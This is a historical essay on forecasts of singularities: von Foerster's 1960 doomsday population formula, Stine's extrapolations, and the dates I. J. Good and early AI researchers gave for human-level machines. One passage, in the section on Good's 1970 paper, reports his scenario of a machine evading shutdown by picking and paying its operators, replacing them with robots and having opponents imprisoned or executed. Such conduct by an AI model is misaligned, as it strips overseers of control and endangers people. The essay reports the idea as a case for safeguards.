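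The subtitle of von Foerster's paper says the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last ...". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" the population will become infinite and fill the universe, and that he was using the equation to get attention. Other outlets left out the subtitle's condition, as Science News did in *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

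### Demographers answer

Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two batches of letters responding to the paper in 1961, and three cartoons by Walt Kelly, the creator of *Pogo*. The March batch, *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), included letters from medical researchers and mathematicians. With the authors' reply, it filled eleven pages of *Science*, where the original paper had filled five. A letter from the demographer Ansley Coale followed in June and drew another reply.

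The dispute was partly about method. Since the 1930s demographers had forecast births, deaths and migration separately for each age group and then added up the results. They could ask why a particular country's birth rate should keep rising, or its death rate keep falling, but could not find the answer in a curve fitted to the world total. Von Foerster's side thought the detail hid the one thing that mattered, that people together keep enlarging the resources they live on.

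They also disagreed about what a date commits its author to. Demographers liked to call their figures projections, meaning what followed arithmetically from assumed birth and death rates, and left the reader to decide whether the assumptions would hold. A forecast is a statement about what will happen. In April 1962 the three authors returned to *Science* with a letter on "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction excuses demographers when the population exceeds their figures, but by the same standard "Doomsday" was also a projection, with its assumption printed under the title.

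Some of mainstream demographers' own forecasts also proved wrong. Raymond Pearl and others had fitted logistic curves to the human population earlier in the century, and *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how the population passed each ceiling they predicted without pausing. A set of lecture slides, *Human Population 2018* (2018), similarly compares actual growth with the projections current in 1960, some of which had the population levelling off around 1980. The population instead kept following the doomsday curve until about 1999.

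For a long time, the joking 1960 formula predicted world population better than the serious work did. In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. With its 1960 constants, the formula gives 3.6 billion people for that year, and there were about 4.1 billion. In 1987 Umpleby published an update in the same journal, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula gives 4.7 billion for that year, and the world reached 5 billion that summer. Brad Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still ahead in 1994, about halfway between the 1960 paper and its predicted date in 2026.

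### Ahead of schedule and slowing down

The formula predicts the growth rate as well as the size of the population, since the rate must equal k divided by the years left until the predicted date. The growth rate was a better check than the size, or at least a faster one. The table compares both predictions with the United Nations' current estimates, rounded.

| Date | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate from the formula (% a year) | Actual growth rate (% a year) |
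|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | infinite | 0.9 |

In the 1960s the world's population grew at a little over 2 per cent a year, faster than the formula required, and moved ahead of schedule. By about 1975 the actual and required growth rates were equal. After that the population was still ahead of schedule, but its lead shrank every year, from almost six years in 1975 to about three in 1987 and none in the mid-1990s. Umpleby's title was correct, but the trend it described had ended more than ten years earlier. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), which uses growth rates, dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

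The population in the last row is a projection. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses the UN's median figure for 2025, which is 8.23 billion, growing by about 0.88 per cent a year. This gives about 8.3 billion for the Friday in question. The 1960 constants give a population of eight billion in late 2003, but the world didn't reach that number until November 2022.

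Recalculating the date from newer figures also shows the change. If k is 1, the years remaining equal the population divided by its yearly increase. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner tried an equation of this kind in 1975, using data published in 1971 to estimate a world population of about 3.7 billion, growing by 74 million a year. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), he got 54 years from 1972, which is 2026 again. (Dividing the rounded figures gives 50.) The same division gives the early 2040s with figures for 1987 and about 2139 with those for 2025, so the predicted doomsday is now further away than it was in 1972.

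Population growth slowed because birth rates fell. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* finds that war, poverty and epidemics seem not to have slowed global growth at all, and that only a widening decline in fertility has. Women had about five children on average in 1960 and have between two and two and a half now. In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first and the population grows rapidly, then birth rates fall too. Parents have smaller families when they expect their children to survive, live in cities, send their daughters to school and can get contraceptives. China imposed strict limits on births, but fertility also fell in most countries that had no such policy.

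The world therefore has half the birth rate of 1960 and a little over two children per family, which is close to the peoplo-stat's setting, and it got there mostly without the peoplo-stat. This is a problem for the hypothesis about coalitions. Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that more people in closer contact would find ways to feed and protect more people. But they treated the ability to support children and the wish to have them as one quantity, a, and once people were able enough to support children, they wanted fewer.

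### The refit of 2025

Yakovenko fitted the curve again with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, plotting 1/N instead of N. If growth is hyperbolic with k equal to 1, the points lie on a falling straight line, and the singularity is where the line meets the time axis. The points from about 1700 to 2000 do lie on such a line, which meets the axis in 2030. With sixty-five years of new data and much better historical estimates, the date moved by less than four years, which is within the error that the 1960 paper gave.

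Before 1700 the points lie on a different curve. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, so slowly that it took 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7, and then somewhat faster than exponentially. This earlier curve also runs to infinity, but in the year 3130. Around 1693 growth switched to the steeper curve, a change Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Global population*, another reanalysis of data up to 2023, finds several such switches, including one at the fall of the Roman Empire.

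Elizabeth I could not have predicted 2026 to within 110 years, as the 1960 paper joked she could. Even with accurate figures up to her own time and an excellent mathematician, she would have got something like 3130. The paper's estimate of her precision assumed that its formula already held in her day, but on Yakovenko's figures it began to hold about ninety years after her death. A forecaster in 1690 would have missed by eleven centuries because the data predated the steam engine, and no error bar would have accounted for that.

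Even over the period when the curve fits well, the data constrain the date only loosely. Yakovenko cites a 2001 study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fixed the singularity at 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found the best exponent for each date. These were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and all three gave decent fits to the population up to 2000. A curve that reaches infinity later but more steeply looks much like one that gets there earlier and more gently, at least until the singularity is close. Yakovenko can rule out the later dates only by using the points after 2000 and an assumption about how the curve bends away from infinity.

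That assumption has problems too. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a rounded peak, in which the population reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's estimate for 2025 is already 8.23 billion, and it expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, and argues that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is reasonable for the broad pattern, but it is a poor defence of a particular year. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had also misdated the change when he rounded off the curve earlier. In 1996 he proposed that the yearly increase in population would be greatest around 2007. He later moved the date to 2000, but the increase had peaked before then.

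### Infinite speed by 1982

In May 1961, six months after "Doomsday", G. Harry Stine used the same kind of reasoning in an essay for *Analog*, "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". Stine, a former rocket engineer working for a research company in New York, extrapolated trend curves for various human achievements. In a passage quoted in the mailing-list post *STINE*, he wrote that the curve for the speed of manned vehicles showed "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He thought that it might be sooner, "but the curve becomes asymptotic by 1982", meaning that it turns vertical there. Another curve, for life expectancy, implied that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

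Stine had some reason to distrust caution, since a forecaster who stuck to what seemed reasonable at the time would usually predict events too late. An anthology's introductory note to an excerpt from Stine's essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* describes a set of forecasts compiled from the best-informed sources. They put the launch of the Echo satellite in 1963 and the first Soviet probe to Venus in early 1962. Echo went up eight months after the forecasts were published, and the Venus probe left in February 1961.

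But the speed curve is much worse than von Foerster's population curve. People produce the next generation, so a larger population can grow faster, but speed has no similar mechanism. The curve joins horses, trains, propeller aircraft, jets and rockets, each with its own top speed, and it keeps rising only if somebody invents a faster kind of vehicle in time. In 1961 nothing had yet followed the rocket, and special relativity, which was already well tested, ruled out travelling faster than light. Yuri Gagarin had just orbited the Earth at about 28,000 kilometres an hour, and the speed of light is nearly forty thousand times that. By 1982 the fastest that anyone had travelled was about 39,900 kilometres an hour, on Apollo 10's return from the Moon in 1969.

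The life-expectancy curve fails because most of the past gain came from saving infants and children. An American born in 1900 could expect to live 47 years, and one born in 1960 about 70. Those who had already reached 65 could expect another 12 years in 1900 and a little over 14 in 1960. Once nearly all children survive, further gains have to come from slowing old age, where the trend was far flatter. American life expectancy in 2000 was about 77.

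Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, recommended the essay as a classic that contained many of the key ideas behind the singularity, and as a lesson in how far wrong naive extrapolation can go. The Australian writer Damien Broderick (1996) replied that he had recently asked Stine about these predictions for a book, and that Stine did not retract them but referred him to a follow-up article, "Science Fiction Is STILL Too Conservative".

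François Meyer and Jacques Vallee gave the idea a more academic form in 1975. In "The Dynamics of Long-Term Growth", they argued that both technology and population grow faster than exponentially over long periods. Their approach has the same problem as Stine's use of speeds. A long-term curve for technology combines many unrelated inventions, so extending it assumes that new inventions will arrive at ever shorter intervals.

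### What an infinity in a formula can tell a forecaster

No population can be infinite, so von Foerster's formula had to fail before 13 November 2026. The curve is smooth all the way up, so its shape doesn't show how long before. To estimate that, one has to consider what actual people would have to do for the population to keep following the curve.

Space would have run out surprisingly late. With the 1960 constants, the world would have had 179 billion people a year before the end, and its land would have been about as crowded on average as Bangladesh is now. Land per person would not have fallen to one square foot until the last hour. Births set a much tighter limit. By 2002 the world's population would have had to grow at 4 per cent a year, roughly the rate that Kenya reached around 1980 and about as fast as any large country has ever grown through births alone. From May 2025 it would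 have had to double in less time than a pregnancy takes. The formula was therefore bound to fail a couple of decades before its date, well before people could be squeezed to death.

Yakovenko gives a more general argument that the formula should fail even earlier. In hyperbolic growth, the time it takes for things to change appreciably equals the time left before the singularity. Three centuries before the singularity, this is 300 years, so a society can adjust over many generations. But people live for some decades, and a population cannot keep speeding up once this time shrinks to a single lifetime. He compares this with turbulence in a fluid, where the same pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales until friction takes over. In 1960 the time left was 67 years, so by this reasoning the formula was due to stop working at about the time it was published. The growth rate peaked within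 a decade.

Zaccone and colleagues object to the infinity on mathematical grounds. They derive the hyperbola as an approximation to a broader law, in which the growth rate depends exponentially on population size. The approximation holds only while the feedback is weak, and the feedback is strong near the singularity, so the hyperbola no longer follows from the law there. This is correct, but with the same positive feedback the full law grows faster than the hyperbola and reaches infinity sooner. The population in their model avoids infinity because the feedback changes sign. Fitted to the UN's figures for 2025 to 2050, the feedback is negative, so the growth rate falls as the population rises.

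Defenders of such formulas can reasonably reply that the infinity was a sign of coming change, not the prediction itself. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) argues that the doubling time was heading for zero, so some fundamental change had to be coming. Sandberg quoted the same thought about singularities in general. Growth must obviously stop on a finite planet, but the hyperbola also suggested how soon. At a steady 2 per cent a year, three billion people would need about 650 years to fill the land at one per square foot, while on the hyperbola they would need only 66. Somebody who took the hyperbola seriously in 1960 would have correctly concluded that the growth pattern of the previous two or three centuries would end within the lifetime of children already born. The logistic forecasters who expected an early ceiling were wrong about how many people there would be when that pattern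 ended.

The date in such a forecast is only the latest by which growth must depart from the curve. Population growth did so about sixty years before the predicted date, and the equation didn't indicate whether the change would come through famine, war, migration into space or smaller families. A forecaster who interprets the infinity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence is adding their own assumption.

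Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) connects the two. It reads von Foerster's coalition as a loop in which more people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and so on towards a singularity. In his account, the loop broke in the 1960s, when population growth slowed and new wealth no longer led to new researchers. He suggests that AI might repair it, because money could then buy researchers directly. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, with machines in place of additional people. The idea is reasonable, but it does not support von Foerster's date of 2026. The speed of the new loop would depend on how quickly machines improve machine research, which Ray Solomonoff, after Good, tried to model with equations that have their own infinity point. Von Foerster's equation rests on twenty-four estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, which contain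 no information about that speed, so even if 2026 has been an eventful year for AI, the equation did not predict it.

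## I. J. Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good made four forecasts about machines between the end of 1958 and 1970, each with its own hedges and each for a slightly different event. Unlike von Foerster, who had two thousand years of population estimates but was not forecasting machines, Good had no series of figures to fit a curve to.

Good gave his earliest estimate in a lecture at Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed the following June. He guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his essay in a 1962 anthology he co-edited, gave the date as 1978. His 1965 paper gave only a latest date, the end of the century. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) returned to a central date, which Luke Muehlhauser (2016),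 who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes as "c. 1994 ± 10".

| Forecast | Event | Central year | Range | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture of December 1958, printed 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1978 | 1972 to 1988 | 20 years |
| Essay of 1962 | Machines that set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | None given | 16 years |
| Paper of 1965, first drafted in April 1963 | An ultraintelligent machine | None given | By the end of 2000, more probable than not | Up to about 38 years from the first draft |
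| Paper of 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 1984 to 2004 | 24 years |

The lecture and the 1962 essay both give 1978 as the central year, since the lecture's estimate was 20 years from December 1958. By 1970, Good had moved his estimate 16 years later, to 1994. He now thought the machine was 24 years away, up from 16 in 1962.

### Twenty years, give or take a factor

Good's lecture was mainly about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It was supposed to learn to tell shapes apart by reinforcement, without anyone programming in their definitions. Good liked the aim, and he listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions so far, but he had little evidence that the perceptron worked. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, nobody had properly reported the experiments, and there was "a rumour"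 that a perceptron could distinguish squares from circles.

Good brought up the 20-year figure near the end, because anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains has to guess the chances of success. His argument against an early success was the huge number of neurons in the human cortex. He added that the chimpanzee has almost as many, presumably meaning that numbers alone are not enough. His arguments for an early success were that within ten years electronic parts would be small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, and that engineers can select intelligently, whereas evolution is blind and wasteful. But evolution had a very long time and a whole planet to work with, and Good conceded that making life from chemicals might be easier than making a brain.

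These considerations are sensible, but only the forecast about parts is stated in years. Good could have written 10 or 50 years instead of 20 without changing any of his reasons.

Good qualified his estimate of 20 years. He allowed for an error of a factor of one and a half either way, which gives a range from a little over 13 years to 30 and leaves more room for delay than for early success. He didn't say how confident he was in this range. He also said that the estimate applied only "if it is done during the next 100 years", which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he put that at 60 per cent, and thought that success within that time was as likely to come before 20 years as after, he would have given only a 30 per cent chance of a useful artificial brain by 1978. He may therefore have thought that there would probably be no such machine by then.

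Good also gave a reason not to expect a series of steadily better artificial brains from which forecasters could extrapolate. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having many exceedingly good ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

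### From a lizard to a baby Newton

By 1962 computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, but Good did not consider these skills the main steps towards intelligence. He described a baby as the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. On this view, nearly all the design work was done before humans existed. Although a small lizard cannot play draughts, the main problem was therefore to build a machine with its "latent intelligence".

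Good thought that builders who could match a lizard with a machine could probably match a baby "at many times the expense", because a lizard is held back by its small brain. For a small percentage more in cost, they could build a "baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, and medicine would make giant strides every month.

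Good thought the gap between human-level and superhuman AI was very small. In 1965 he made the point in terms of cost, replying to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. On that assumption, a predicted date for a human-level machine is also roughly a prediction for an ultraintelligent one.

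The weak point is the step from the lizard to the baby, which assumes that a design that works for a small brain will also work for a much larger one. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good considered whether a brain above a certain size would be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human brains, for instance that a larger head would make people top-heavy. In another note, he passed on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with small artificial networks may be very misleading about large ones.

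Even if every step is sound, the argument gives only an order of events. To get a date from it, Good needed to know when engineers would match the lizard, which he did not estimate.

### What ten billion neurons can tell a forecaster

Good offered 1978 "for what it is worth" and estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. That range includes the $100 million he had mentioned in the 1958 lecture. He attributed the high cost to the size of the cerebral cortex, which he took to have some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. He added that his estimate might be too high, since future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

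The figures make a large cost plausible. Five hundred million dollars spread over 10 billion neurons is five cents for each, or a twentieth of a cent for each of the trillion dendrites. But if one component is a million times as fast as a neuron, it might do the work of a million neurons by handling them in turn. Ten thousand components would then be enough, at $50,000 each for the same budget. The neuron count is therefore consistent with almost any total until the machine's design and the cost of its parts are settled, and the essay does not give a price for a part.

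Good's neuron count was rough. He gave 5 billion for the cortex in his lecture and returned to that figure in 1965. Current estimates are about 16 billion for the cortex and 86 billion for the whole brain. This roughly threefold error for the cortex is small compared with the cost range, which spans a factor of a hundred.

The count of 10 billion does not support the date of 1978. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same figure in a 1963 article, which Muehlhauser quotes, but wrote that even with that many circuit elements, people would "by no means, know how to connect them up" to simulate a brain. He expected no spectacular results from imitating neurons in the next decade or two without a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

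Good's date of 1978 most likely comes from his own lecture, since he gave it in 1958 and had guessed 20 years. His figures can also be made to give 1978 by adding a trend in prices, as later writers did with the cost of computing, but the match is a coincidence. In the 1965 paper Good supposed a price of $10 for an artificial neuron, or $100 billion for 10 billion of them. The price would have to fall two-hundredfold to reach his earlier figure of $500 million. If it halved every two years from 1963, this would take about 15 years, and the machine would become affordable in 1978. If it halved every year, the date would be 1971, and if it halved every three years, 1986. Good did not do this calculation, and no established rate was available to him.

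In the essay's one statement about growth, Good expected work on artificial intelligence to expand exponentially for "say the next eight years", because programmers could now modify their programs in minutes instead of weeks. Eight years is only half of the time to 1978, and the statement is about how much work would be done, not how much remained.

It is also unclear what Good expected in 1978. He gave that year as his guess for when "all this" would come to pass, after describing the baby Newton, the explosion in science, mass unemployment and a summit meeting at which American and Soviet machines decide to merge. He immediately added that he might be entirely wrong. Machines might reach a ceiling. They would then be "fantastically useful" for finding information, and would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but mostly without inspiration by the standards of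 gifted people. In that case, he thought the main hope for an explosion of progress would be to breed human geniuses. He considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

### What the 1965 paper adds

Good based *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, so he wrote most of it within about a year of the essay in which he gave the date 1978. The publication date therefore makes the paper's forecast look more like a third stage in his thinking than it was.

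The forecast may also be consistent with the earlier estimates. Someone whose best guess is 1978 should certainly think the machine more likely than not by the end of 2000. The lecture's "odds on" for the next hundred years, with most of the probability before 1989, implies nearly the same thing.

However, a remark elsewhere in the paper shows that Good had given up 1978 by May 1964 at the latest. He thought that until there was an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work might come from people and computers in very close partnership. What they achieved "by say 1980" was likely to persuade donors to make large grants for further development. If those grants were to come after 1980, the machine could hardly arrive in 1978. Good did not replace the date with another year until 1970.

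Most of the paper is about how such a machine might work. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, and thought computers would probably come to work about a million times as fast as the brain. But the cortex has about 5 billion neurons, many of them working at once. A computer that dealt with one neuron at a time, a million times as fast, would still be 5,000 times too slow, and far slower if it had to handle each neuron's thousands of connections separately. Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of units operating together. He suggested giving each unit a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two units on nearly the same frequency would be connected, and training would strengthen the connection by bringing their frequencies closer together.

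Good was not certain that an ultraintelligent machine would need as much hardware as the brain's neuron count suggests. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may spend much of its activity guarding against errors, and a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations. This uncertainty makes it even harder to derive a date from the neuron count.

The largest part of the theory concerns meaning. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that become active together. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, which many assemblies share. When an assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active for up to about ten seconds and make related assemblies more likely to fire next. Good suggested that a statement's meaning physically consists of these still-active subassemblies.

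He also proposed a way to measure it. Take a possible next thought, A, and compare how likely it is after someone hears that a statement is true with how likely it is after they hear that it is false:

log [P(A | told the statement is true) / P(A | told the statement is false)].

The values of this expression for every possible next thought in every state of mind represent what the statement means to that person. For example, a report that a bridge is closed would have a high value for thoughts about the ferry and a low value for thoughts about driving across.

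Good included this in an engineering paper because a machine would need less storage if it recorded ideas rather than wordings. If each idea could be worded in a hundred ways, a machine that stored wordings would need a hundred times as much space as one that stored ideas. To record which ideas go together, it would need 10,000 links for each pair of ideas, because any wording of one could occur with any wording of the other. Good admitted that the hundred was a pure guess, but the point holds for any large number.

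The theory matters for the date because it implies that the machine's builders need not solve every problem of semantics first. A large enough network could learn meanings through reward and punishment, as a child does. But Good had no working network of this kind, and he wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". He said that one of the most vital problems was to make sure the network would form general concepts, such as "vehicle" from ferries and buses, and he expected the necessary experiments to be laborious and expensive.

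### The case for building it soon

Good opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He defended this only briefly. He thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve the problems that "microbes and men" had created as well as those it created itself.

Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, which the economist Charles Carter had put at £100 billion or more. He noted that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might instead make people redundant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million (about $280 million at the time). At $10 each, that would buy 28 million artificial neurons, less than 0.3 per cent of the 10 billion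 in his calculation.

If success is worth a megakeynes, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would justify spending a thousandth of a keynes. This calculation leaves out the possibility, which Good had just raised, that the machine's value is negative. With stakes that large, even a small chance of disaster would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

This argument is about what people should do. It would be just as strong if the machine were two centuries away, so it cannot be evidence that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. It may still have influenced Good's expectations, because if everyone came to share his view of the stakes, the project would be funded and the machine might be built. He was not optimistic about the funding, and remarked that even the smaller sum might be hard to get "without first building the machine!"

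### Why the date moved

Good's four forecasts can be read as initial guesses by a statistician who was honest about how little he knew. Gizmodo describes his approach to probability as Bayesian, meaning that he was willing to start from a personal belief and revise it as evidence came in. He gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any evidence for it. The 1965 paper describes estimating "the probabilities of events that have never occurred" as one of the main difficulties in information retrieval, and Good wrote a monograph on the subject.

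Some delay in the predicted date is also reasonable. If the machine depends on a discovery that is equally likely in any year, each year without it pushes the expected date back by a year, just as someone who keeps rolling a die without getting a six always has the same average wait for one. Good's 16 years in 1962 would then still have been 16 years in 1970, which gives 1986. Waiting can therefore account for half of the move from 1978 to 1994, but the other half would require discouraging evidence.

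Good had reason to revise his date because the methods he was relying on had suffered setbacks, though these may not be what changed his mind. In 1962 he had written that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible. According to Muehlhauser, an American advisory committee reported in 1966 that nobody had machine-translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of doing so. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and research funding for such networks soon dwindled.

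The less generous reading is that Good attached numbers to a hunch, and the ranges support it. In 1958 he expected to wait between 13 and 30 years. In 1970 he gave a range of 1984 to 2004, a wait of between 14 and 34 years. After twelve years of research, his central estimate of the wait and his uncertainty about it had barely changed. The 1994 date also lies outside his 1958 range. That isn't a serious failure if he meant the range to be right about two times in three, but he never said how often it should be right.

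Good was frank about his uncertainty, and he revised his estimate in the right direction. But the years were still guesses, not based on any measured trend. His range showed how unsure he felt, but he had to guess its width too.

### The paper of 1970

The 1970 paper appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Good divided computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come, and discussed many future uses for them. He gave a new date for the ultraintelligent machine but relied on an argument about it that he had already published.

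The new material was about safety. The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces a passage in which Good argued that the consequences of an ultraintelligent machine would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them, even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon. He wanted somebody to start an association to do this, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, four years before the earliest date in his forecast.

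He also explained why being ready to switch off the power might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

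Hardly anyone took up the 1970 paper's ideas about superintelligence. The paper was briefly famous because Good had let slip some details of his secret wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. People continued to quote the 1965 paper instead. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated its opening claim about the survival of man almost word for word, and Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* reproduces its forecast for the twentieth century. The closest thing to the association Good proposed is the organisation now called MIRI, which was founded in 2000, originally to speed up the development of AI. The first article to cite the 1970 paper for its ideas about superintelligence seems to be one by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in 2012, eight years after the latest date in Good's range.

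## What AI researchers expected, and what their critics answered

Good had no working machine to support his guess of 1978, but the founders of artificial intelligence had working programs and took them as evidence of what would follow. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, written by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic treatise on logic. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice, and in 1962 it won a game against an experienced human player. At MIT, James Slagle's 1961 program solved 84 of 86 calculus problems, and in 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved school algebra problems stated in English.

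A user could tell STUDENT that the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of his advertisements, and that he runs 45 of them. The program would answer that Tom gets 162 customers. It cut the text into phrases and replaced certain words with arithmetic symbols, so "is" became an equals sign and "times" a multiplication sign. Bobrow pointed out that it would therefore misread "the number of times I went to the movies" as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies".

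### From the first programs to a date

The researchers knew that their programs were narrow, but they expected the same methods to lead to human-level intelligence. In the anthology *Computers and Thought* (1963), Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman placed existing programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence that led up to human beings, and wrote that nobody had produced any evidence of an insurmountable obstacle along it. According to a later account by Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), the young researchers believed that whoever found the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence.

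Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that early AI researchers' optimism was reasonable on the evidence of the time. They examine the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The workshop's organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Several of them had long experience of making simple models of hard problems and then refining them. Computers already did calculations that had once required skilled people, and nobody yet knew that everyday conversation would be far harder to program. But the IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had only 73,728 bits of memory (about nine kilobytes), so anyone who expected intelligence from such machines had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

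To get a date from a continuum, a forecaster had to know how fast programs were moving along it, and nobody had a unit for measuring that. Marvin Minsky of MIT came closest to a measurement in a 1961 panel discussion, when he said that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude more difficult than it had two or three years earlier. The computer was the same, so better programs must have produced the whole gain. To extend this rate into the future, a forecaster would have had to decide what makes one problem ten times as difficult as another, and how many tenfold steps separate algebra from ordinary conversation. Minsky did not attempt this, and neither did anyone else who gave a date in those years.

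### Simon in 1957 and 1960

In November 1957 Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that the world already had machines that think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no year for this, but he set ten-year deadlines for narrower events, including a computer becoming world chess champion and a computer writing music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. Muehlhauser thinks Simon probably expected highly general machines within a few decades, which is a fair inference given how much researchers thought depended on chess.

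Three years later Simon did give a date, writing that machines would be technologically capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, but they tend to leave out the next sentence, which is about the jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage. He listed work that requires dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face service.

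Muehlhauser thinks this passage makes it unclear whether Simon was talking about human-level AI at all. But because of comparative advantage, it can be worth employing people even for work that machines could do better. Suppose a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and clears rubble twice as fast. While machines are scarce, an employer does best to use them for the accounts and leave the rubble to people, even though machines are faster at both. Simon could therefore expect people to keep their jobs and still mean "any work" literally.

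A better reason for doubt is that Simon's sentence does not require a single machine. He would have been right if one machine laid bricks, another translated Russian and every other job had its own specialized machine, even if none of them could match an ordinary adult across intellectual work. He was badly wrong about 1980 on either reading, but his forecast is comparable with Good's only if he meant a single machine that could do every job.

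### Minsky and McCarthy

Minsky's best-documented forecasts are less specific than Simon's. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, so the forecast covered about 55 years, and the word "may" made it nearly impossible to prove wrong. In 1967 he was bolder, convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this gives a date between 1992 and 1997.

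The 1961 panel discussion includes an early attempt to make such optimism more precise. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, had given a lecture on what computers could not yet do, after admitting that he was no expert on them. John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, told Pierce that his picture was almost completely false because it was static. Minsky then offered some bets, for instance that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. The bets had no deadline, so he could not lose them, and Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

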